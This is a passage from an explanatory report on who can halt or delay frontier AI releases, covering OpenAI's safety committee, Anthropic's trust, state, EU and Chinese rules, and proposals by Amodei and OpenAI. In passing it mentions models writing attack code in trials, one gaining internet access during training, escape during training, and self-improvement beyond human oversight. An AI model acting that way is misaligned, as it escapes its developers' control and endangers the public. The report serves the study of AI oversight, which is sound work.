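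OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. He cannot veto the change, but disputes under the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. This is an improvement on 2024, when OpenAI's board could apparently have weakened the committee without telling anyone. But the notice requirement does not cover changes in membership, so the foundation's board could probably replace a troublesome member without giving notice.

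Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained much the same terms. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, in this case all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), her conditions included the mission-only rule for safety decisions, the SSC's power to halt releases, and advance notice of significant changes in governance. She also required that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, not sit on the company's board. OpenAI could not free itself from the commitments it made to both states by persuading only one attorney general to relax them.

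### How the committee has used its power

Shortly after the agreements, Kolter said they largely confirmed powers his committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). He said the committee could request delays until the company put certain safeguards in place, but declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter testified in May 2026 in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), he said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that it had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that there had been no pushback.

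This testimony is good evidence that the committee has affected releases. It also suggests that asking questions may be the committee's most useful power. Unlike the SAG, the SSC can apparently delay a release by taking its time, at least when the company is waiting for the committee's final review.

But Kolter's account leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long, and what OpenAI had to change, so it doesn't show how strong the committee is. The lack of pushback may mean that management accepts the committee's authority, that the delays were short, or that the product teams had their own reasons to wait. Kolter has described the committee as requesting delays, while the memorandum allows it to require them. If management agreed every time, it is still unknown what would happen if it refused.

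It is also not publicly known whether the SSC played a part in OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. In its November 2026 account of how it manages risk, OpenAI mentions the committee's oversight of safety determinations, but "oversight" could mean anything from reading a report afterwards to approving decisions in advance.

### Staff, independence and scope

The SSC can halt a dangerous release only if it recognises the danger, and Not For Private Gain doubts, in a September 2026 report, that the committee has the people to do this. All the committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaigners found no public evidence that the foundation had hired anyone to help oversee the company. The foundation had hired people to give away money and run its operations, but it had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company "ensures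 safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

Without its own staff, the committee has to rely largely on reports by people who work for Altman. Kolter can ask for transcripts of a model's trials, but he may not know to ask if the summary of several hundred trials leaves out the handful in which the model wrote attack code. Regular contact with OpenAI's safety teams, which the company promised in 2024, would make this less likely, but those teams have other work and report to other managers.

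The foundation could probably get more help if its directors wanted it. Under the memorandum, the company must provide, free of charge, the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the foundation's board has the final say if they disagree about what it needs. So the directors could ask for a dozen engineers to examine test results, and the company would have difficulty refusing a reasonable request. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page published a year after the agreements, claims that the memorandum requires the foundation to staff the SSC properly, which is more specific than the actual requirement.

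Most of the directors who would make that request also sit on the board that would receive it. When Not For Private Gain wrote its report, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Altman sits on both. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The memorandum requires these directors to take annual training on their duties to each board, which may help a conscientious director notice a conflict but would not remove it.

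The foundation has its own financial interest in the company. At the restructuring it held a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that this right gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed and might bias the SSC. Paragraph 8 forbids committee members to consider shareholders' interests, but a member could tell herself that more money for the foundation's charitable work serves the mission.

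The committee's scope is also uncertain because OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether the committee must approve a contract with the Pentagon. It is also not known whether anyone told the committee about earlier containment failures before the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. The *Preparedness Framework*, which predates the restructuring, does not mention the committee's power to require safeguards, so an employee who relied on it to find out who could stop a release might never learn about that power.

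Much of this criticism depends on what OpenAI has not published, and the committee may have help that outsiders do not know about. OpenAI could settle several of these questions in the annual public report on its mission that the memorandum requires. By September 2026 the first report was nearly due, but the company had not published it.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

One of the campaigners' complaints is now out of date. On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, so he is the second foundation director who does not sit on it. His appointment met the requirement in both states' agreements about six weeks before the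 deadline.

Christiano is also more likely than most directors to object to a release. He has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on a path that reduces the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as closer to public relations than to proactive governance, because it came during an uproar over the company's safety practices. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted to reassure its critics. But whatever the company's reasons for appointing him, Christiano has a vote on the committee and can use it to oppose a release.

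Christiano cannot outvote the rest of the SSC. In November 2025 the committee had four members, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. If those three stayed when Christiano joined, he and Kolter are the only two of the five members without a seat on that board. Christiano also remains an adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His appointment adds considerable technical knowledge to the SSC but does not give it a full-time member or a staff.

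### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. Its power to elect directors comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes as the foundation of the arrangement. The number of directors the trustees could elect was to increase gradually, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the increases depended on time and on how much money the company raised.

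The trust is meant to have five trustees, with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they would not lose money from a delay. This is a clear advantage over most of OpenAI's foundation directors, who also serve the company. But Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

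Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 left the trust's majority in place and gave the seven founders control of most other shareholder votes. The founders' control comes from a single Class F share held by a company called Founder LLC. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes this division, citing the revised prospectus.

| Who votes | General shareholder votes | Seats on the seven-member board |
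|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one Class T share | No part in the division of general votes | Appoints and removes four directors |
| Founder LLC, through one Class F share | 50.1% | Majority of the vote on the other three |
| Holders of ordinary Class A shares | 49.9% | Minority of the vote on the other three |

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can direct its share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the general vote through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express. If all seven vote together, they have roughly 61%.

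Outside investors cannot force Anthropic to release a model by electing more commercially minded directors. The prospectus warns them that the company may make decisions against their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. But four founders, including the chief executive whom the board is supposed to supervise, could fill the three board seats that the trust does not. If those three directors support management, the trust's four directors must all agree in order to overrule it.

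Because the trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trustees still make the final choice for their four seats, but if they relied on the committee to suggest candidates, management would have some influence over who supervised it.

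Changing this structure would take substantial agreement among several parties, as Stokel-Walker reports, and Founder LLC can block any measure that needs a majority of the general shareholder vote. This protects the trust from investors who might want to abolish it. Anthropic has also planned for the loss of either special share. Once most founders have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms, which would make it harder for an outsider to replace all the directors at once. If the Class T share passed to someone who did not share Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

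### Who must approve a release at Anthropic

In most cases, nobody outside Anthropic's management has to approve a release. The board and the trust must approve the Risk Report only when a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets that requirement. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the requirement may be easier to change than the trust's power over directors.

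The prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over a powerful but potentially dangerous model, according to Stokel-Walker, and Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it described the trust's role as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Unlike the SSC, the committee has no publicly known right to halt a release.

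The full board could presumably still stop one, since directors can normally give orders to management. Four votes would be enough, and the trust appoints four directors, but those directors would have to learn of the problem in time and decide to intervene. Unlike OpenAI's directors, they must also consider shareholders' interests on safety questions, so in the invented two-week dispute they would have to take the $20 million into account.

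### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do this, but employees revolted, investors put heavy pressure on the company, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

An independent outside review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The episode therefore does not prove that a board cannot stop a dangerous model, because the directors had not tried to stop one. Staff might have reacted differently if the board had published an alarming test result and asked for two more weeks. In its brief public explanation, the board named no specific danger that employees could weigh against the loss of their chief executive.

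The episode shows how a board can lose a dispute it has the legal power to decide. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, but they can't make engineers keep working or investors keep funding the company. If enough of both follow the chief executive, the directors may control a company that can no longer build anything. Some directors might accept that to prevent a catastrophe, but they would find it much harder to accept over a disagreement about someone's honesty, particularly if the staff could continue the same work elsewhere.

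The same thing could happen at Anthropic. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the founders could not use their 50.1% to fill the trust's four seats with people who would bring him back. But they could leave, as all seven did when they quit OpenAI in 2020 to start Anthropic. Several of them now run important parts of its research, and the trustees would have to consider how many employees might go with them.

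### Replacing directors and stopping a release

The trust's power is a slow way to settle a dispute about a single model. If the trustees received a report about the attack code on Friday and the release was due on Tuesday, they could ask the four directors they had appointed to intervene. If one refused, the trustees would have to agree to remove that director, find a willing replacement, and explain the test results to them before the board voted. This might be legally possible over a weekend, but the trustees would have to be very confident in a report they had only just read. The SSC, by contrast, could ask for the missing data on Friday and wait for an answer.

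Stopping one release is also less likely to provoke a revolt. The chief executive and staff keep their jobs, and the company can still release the model once it fixes the problem. This may be one reason Kolter met no pushback while most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats. The cases differ in other ways, and OpenAI might respond very differently if asked to withhold its main product for a year.

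The power to replace directors, however, covers decisions that don't involve a release. A new majority on Anthropic's board could postpone a training run, restrict internal use, move engineers to safety work or dismiss the chief executive. The power might also influence management even if the trustees never use it, because directors who know the trustees can replace them have a reason to ask about safety early. Trustees don't need much technical knowledge to use it, because they have months or years to judge whether four people are doing a good job, whereas the SSC has to judge models, sometimes in a few days.

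A committee that can halt releases may need support from someone who can replace directors. If OpenAI's management ignored an order from the SSC, the foundation could remove the company's directors and appoint others who would enforce it. But nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so most of them would be deciding whether to remove themselves. Anthropic's trustees have no such conflict, but they have no general right to halt a release. Anthropic could give that right to its board's safety and risk committee and require that the trust's appointees make up a majority of the committee.

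## Regulators with power over a developer

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust hold powers that the companies helped to draft. A government can bind a developer that never agreed to supervision, but governments differ widely in how much they can demand. California can fine a company for breaking rules that the company itself published, the European Union can order a model off the market, and China reviews chatbots before the public can use them. Federal officials in the United States have very little written authority over a release, yet in June 2026 they made Anthropic take two of its most capable models offline.

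### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework that explains how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it applies, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

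The company still chooses what to promise in its framework. The state does not set the level of danger that requires a safeguard, and no official has to approve the document. If the company breaks its framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but the act does not let him stop a release.

If the company in the Tuesday dispute had promised in its framework to investigate every safeguard failure before release, releasing on time would break the law. But one violation would cost at most $1 million, while the two-week delay would cost $20 million. Bad publicity, or a court that counted several violations, might raise the cost of releasing on time. If the framework had promised only "appropriate testing", the attorney general would probably have no case.

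So a vague framework exposes a developer to less legal risk than a precise one. The law limits this somewhat by requiring a company to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with its reasons, and by barring it from misleading the public about catastrophic risks or how it manages them. Staff and customers can therefore see when a framework gets weaker, even if the state can't object to the change.

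A complaint in February 2026 showed how hard it can be to establish a breach. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High risk for cyberattacks as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards against the model acting on its own in harmful ways, and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber ability with the ability to work alone for long periods, and that it believed this model lacked that combination. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI may have been right about what it had meant, but it was interpreting a rule it had written itself. No penalty is known to have followed.

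Three months later, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on compliance with the new laws. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic had similarly written a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and complains that the company will make one submission for the law and another "for real".

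A company can reasonably keep its safety policy separate from its legal framework, because a safety policy is more useful if it includes goals the company might miss, and a careful lawyer would remove those goals from any document that carried a penalty. But this means California may not be able to enforce the policy the company describes to the public. If OpenAI broke a promise that appeared only in its *Preparedness Framework*, the attorney general might have to argue that the company had misled people, which is harder than showing that it broke its legal framework.

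Anthropic supported state laws of this kind, but by June 2026 it had decided that they did not go far enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is advancing too quickly for transparency alone to be sufficient.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have judged the release itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The final version drops that ban and largely follows California's law.

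The final act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, where California normally allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules and charge developers fees to pay for its work, but it could not order the two weeks of tests. Its rules may matter more than the larger fines, because an office with its own staff could clarify a vague duty before anyone breaks it.

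President Trump has tried to discourage state laws like these. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" ones and to consider withholding grants from the states that passed them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order cannot block states.

### The European Union's AI Act

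The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission much more power over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission acts through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this category.

| Article | Step | What can happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Alert | A panel of independent scientists warns the AI Office | It suspects a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category |
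| 91 | Documents | The Commission demands records and other information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluation | The AI Office tests the model, if necessary with outside experts and access to source code | The documents are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Measures | The Commission requires compliance, safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
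| 94 | Hearing | The provider answers the case against it, normally with at least ten working days to do so | Before a measure, unless the matter is too urgent |
| 101 | Fine | The Commission fines the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke its duties, or refused a demand, intentionally or through negligence |

The Commission doesn't have to wait for an alert or go through every step in order. The measures in Article 93 are worded as requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one, so in practice they are orders. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, thirty times the sales lost in the hypothetical two-week delay.

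The Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article attaches no such condition to restricting or withdrawing a model, so these harsher measures may be legally easier to impose, although the Commission would still have to show that they were necessary, and the provider could challenge them in court. In many cases the two sides will probably settle first. A provider can offer safeguards during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can then make the offer binding and close the case. California's attorney general negotiated a somewhat similar memorandum with OpenAI.

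This is directive power, since the Commission can specify a measure and make a company carry it out. But it is poorly suited to the Tuesday dispute. If an official in Brussels learned about the attack code on Friday, she could demand the test results, but the company would not have to hold the model while preparing its answer. To restrict it immediately, she would have to treat the case as urgent and act before hearing the company.

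The act also contains much less about what happens before release. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern the European market, and Article 93 does not mention halting a training run. A model used only by its developer's staff in San Francisco might never be subject to these measures, however dangerous it was.

The Commission has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. No fines or withdrawals from the first four months are publicly known, which is unsurprising because many steps may come before either. The Commission may have asked companies for documents without announcing it.

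### China's filing system

China reviews generative AI services before they open to the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most chatbots. Although officially a filing, the process works much like licensing, because provincial and national regulators examine the application and can test the model before they accept it.

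The company has to show that its model responds acceptably. A 2024 technical document sets out the usual tests, which include refusing at least 95% of a set of questions the model should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second limit means a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

In the Tuesday dispute, a Chinese official could decline to accept the filing until the company had run two more weeks of tests. He would not need a lawsuit or an urgent order. The product team would have to persuade him, as it would have to persuade a safety reviewer whose signature it needed.

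But China's approval system mainly protects the state's control of speech. The first risk category in the technical document is content that violates "core socialist values", and a model could pass these tests while being very good at breaking into computers. The interim measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Prior approval is powerful, but here it comes too late to catch a model that escapes during training.

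### Informal power in Washington

The US government tests frontier models before release, but developers take part voluntarily. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of this testing. Trump's executive order 14409 provides for classified benchmarking of models and for "trusted partners" in the process. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody has established criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that the order should have made testing mandatory (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, June 2026).

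Mandatory testing would not by itself let the tester stop a release. Under a framework proposed that same month, every frontier model would have needed a CAISI evaluation before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not have blocked a model, and that developers could have released it anyway if the agency missed a deadline. If CAISI had been too understaffed to meet its deadlines, developers could therefore have released models before their evaluations were finished.

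The White House has influenced AI releases by making requests to developers. In the spring of 2026 it asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that the White House had no specific authority to block the model and no stated threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but it already had a poor relationship with the government and reason not to make it worse. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

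In June, American officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos, and Fable 5 stayed suspended for roughly 18 days. A European provider would normally have at least ten working days to reply before losing access to the market. The officials may have had good reasons to hurry, since a jailbreak in a model that is already public can do harm within hours. But they gave no public explanation, so Anthropic's customers and other developers couldn't tell what would trigger another order.

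In September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It has no legal force, and Trump described it as an agreement to "self-police", according to the Associated Press. Anthropic and OpenAI's foundation already had board committees concerned with safety, so that requirement may have changed little for them. A company that publicly broke its commitments might face a claim that it had deceived people, but nobody could use the accord itself to hold back a model.

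At the signing, Trump said he would choose someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported. The accord doesn't let the force order developers to do anything, and Congress has passed no law letting it stop a release or a training run. Clayton can still make requests, and a developer might hesitate to refuse them after what happened in June.

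### Amodei's proposal

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed replacing these improvised interventions with a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that careful developers can make it safe. But he thinks the industry has to slow down, and he no longer wants companies to set the pace.

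The law proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would apply only to companies at the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model. He also wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company. The government could block the release, training or internal use of any model that presented an unacceptable risk to the public. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's condition that officials follow "a well-defined administrative process" so that they don't make arbitrary or secret decisions. The 90-minute deadline in June may explain why he wants that condition.

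This power would reach further into a company than the EU's does. An American agency could stop a training run like the one in which OpenAI's model gained access to the internet in September, without having to wait for the company to sell the model.

Amodei also wants the agency to block models that cross certain levels of ability without a matching improvement in safety and security. He prefers this to limits on computing power. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency such as CAISI would set the levels, and the essay proposes no specific values.

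An earlier, more specific draft bill from Anthropic would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported in October on a confidential copy of the draft that Politico had obtained. California's SB 53 uses much the same figures, but to help define what a company must write about rather than when officials can act.

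Figures like these would only partly settle the invented dispute. The damage would be well above the limit, but the two sides disagreed about how likely it was, and a rule about the size of the harm doesn't set a minimum likelihood. Somebody at the agency would still have to judge whether the harm was likely enough, perhaps with the same few failed trials as evidence.

#### The 60 to 90 day wait

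The most novel part of Amodei's plan concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Companies already use AI to write code and filter data. Amodei worries about the extreme case, in which each model builds its successor with no human involved or able to follow the work. He thinks this could become possible soon and that no company should do it.

He would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the abilities of later ones. The wait would give people time to study the model before it influenced its successor. Safety research would be exempt, and an agency could extend the period substantially. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the proposal to the "control rod" of a nuclear reactor.

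A waiting period is easier to enforce than a judgement about acceptable risk, because an inspector can check a date. Whether it applies still depends on what counts as "significantly greater capabilities". A developer that improved its model slightly every two weeks might argue that no single version qualified.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled the rule's effect under the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, he estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of only about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that these figures are very uncertain. They depend heavily on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but they suggest that a 90-day wait would cause only a modest delay even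 if everyone obeyed. Lifland likes the idea and wants a longer wait, while Anthropic's own trial uses 14 days.

### Altman and Brockman's limits

Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. For the first, they would mainly have to show that people could monitor what the model was doing.

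OpenAI suggests setting these thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each successive word, or piece of a word. If it gives the N actual words probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (log p₁ + … + log p_N))

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, while one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so developers would limit ability by agreeing on a minimum perplexity.

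Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that falls fairly smoothly as models improve. But the result depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so companies would need a common test. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts text, not how dangerous it is. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks, including cyberattacks, even though its perplexity may barely change. OpenAI seems aware of the problem, since it would use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

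OpenAI does not name anyone who would enforce the limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed much the same idea on 22 November. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* describes a plan for companies to agree on thresholds among themselves. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should begin. Altman called his own version "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

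Amodei has said who could stop a model and OpenAI has suggested what to measure, but neither has given a number. OpenAI's proposal would leave the head of safety in the Tuesday dispute in roughly the same position, unless her company had signed an agreement and chose to honour it. Still, Altman's position has changed a lot since May 2025, when he told a Senate hearing that requiring developers to have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, in *Transcript*).

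### Would the regulator do better?

Brivael Le Pogam, a cofounder of the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei has only moved the danger. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), a website openly scornful of the proposal, he complains that the essay devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could switch it off.

Amodei does ask for a defined process, but a process can't guarantee good decisions. Officials will be blamed if they approve a model that causes a disaster, but they are much less likely to be blamed if holding a model back delays a medicine by a year. A president could also pressure the agency to punish a company he disliked or to leave a friendly one alone. A right to a hearing and to published reasons would make this harder. A right to appeal to a court would also help, but judges usually know even less about AI than the agency does.

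Lifland accepts much of this. He doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring these risks is so poor, and he sees "many huge problems" with giving the government this power. He supports it anyway because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own profits against the public's safety. That comparison seems reasonable, since the invented company's threshold for running the tests was ten times society's, and an agency could make fairly large mistakes and still do better.

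A regulator with power over developers would need enough staff to understand the systems it evaluates. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which advises and develops guidelines. A regulator that had to evaluate every frontier training run and defend its refusals in court would presumably need more.

### Incumbents and rivals

Le Pogam also argues that established companies will write rules that only they can afford to follow. A company like Anthropic can hire dozens of people to prepare risk assessments and negotiate with officials, which would be harder for a smaller rival that had just reached the frontier. Some critics suspected that Anthropic simply wanted the law to hold back competitors while it caught up.

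Amodei's proposed law would exempt companies below the frontier, so a start-up with an ordinary product would have nothing to file. This only partly answers the objection, because the start-up would face the cost just as it became a serious competitor. But Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and he says that obeying the law should not protect a developer from lawsuits over harm it causes. A company trying to lock in its position would more likely ask for one national rule and a shield from liability.

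The waiting period could also hurt whichever company is ahead. Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company with a three-month lead would spend most or all of it waiting before its best model could help develop the next one. The wait would therefore help Anthropic if it were behind and hurt it if it were ahead.

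### Competition with China

Trump's main argument against strict rules is that China could catch up. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his warning that heavy regulation might slow American progress. Chinese developers would not have to obey an American waiting period. Freedom Bunker cites Amodei's estimate that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day rule delayed each generation by 90 days, the delays over two generations could use up a six-month lead.

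The actual loss should be smaller, because engineers could keep working without the newest model. Amodei also wants to slow China down by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, and protecting the weights of American models from theft. He supports three bills on chip exports, which lawmakers were negotiating to include in the year-end defence bill, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Slowing China would give American developers more time to be careful, and the waiting period would be harder to defend if these measures failed.

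Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. He believes making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than any US lead, so domestic rules can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further, with a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. A ban would spare officials many of the judgements that Amodei's agency would have to make about individual models. They would still have to decide which models counted as superintelligent, and an American ban would not bind China either.

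### Leaving the decision to the companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, argues that responsibility belongs with the people building the models. He said Amodei has no business running Anthropic if he really believes that frontier AI could end humanity. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, likewise told developers in September to police themselves without waiting for anyone's permission. Freedom Bunker reports both remarks.

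This argument has some merit. A chief executive can delay his own model without a new law, as Amodei had just shown, and he knows more about it than an official in Washington. A company that asks to be regulated can also seem to be excusing its own lack of restraint.

But a company's own precautions can't protect the public from a careless competitor. Amodei supports voluntary efforts such as the White House accord, but he replies that a single company abandoning its commitments would be enough to put people at risk. Sacks's argument also doesn't address the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone. If Amodei resigned and closed Anthropic, its customers could move to developers that were less worried about the risks.

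Lawsuits can hold a company responsible without a regulator, but only for damage that victims can prove it caused and that it can afford to pay for. If courts made the company in the invented dispute pay for all the damage, its threshold for running the tests would fall from 4% to 0.4%, the same as for everyone else. This would be a large improvement, and the state would not have to judge the model in advance. But a disaster that killed millions of people would bankrupt any developer long before it had compensated the victims. Amodei therefore wants regulation in addition to liability, and thezvi agrees.

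### Prospects in Congress

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". But Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives.

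A bill normally needs 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, which would take four Republicans if every Democrat supported it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks this is probably achievable because several Republican senators already want to act. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin expects that to be very hard without weakening the rules so much that they would be of little use.

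He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as requiring companies to protect model weights from Chinese theft before training more powerful models. Under such a rule, officials would have a reason to delay a training run without having to judge how dangerous the model might become. States may also act sooner than Congress, since Democrats took full control of six more state governments in the same elections.

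## Officials who approve or stop AI systems inside government

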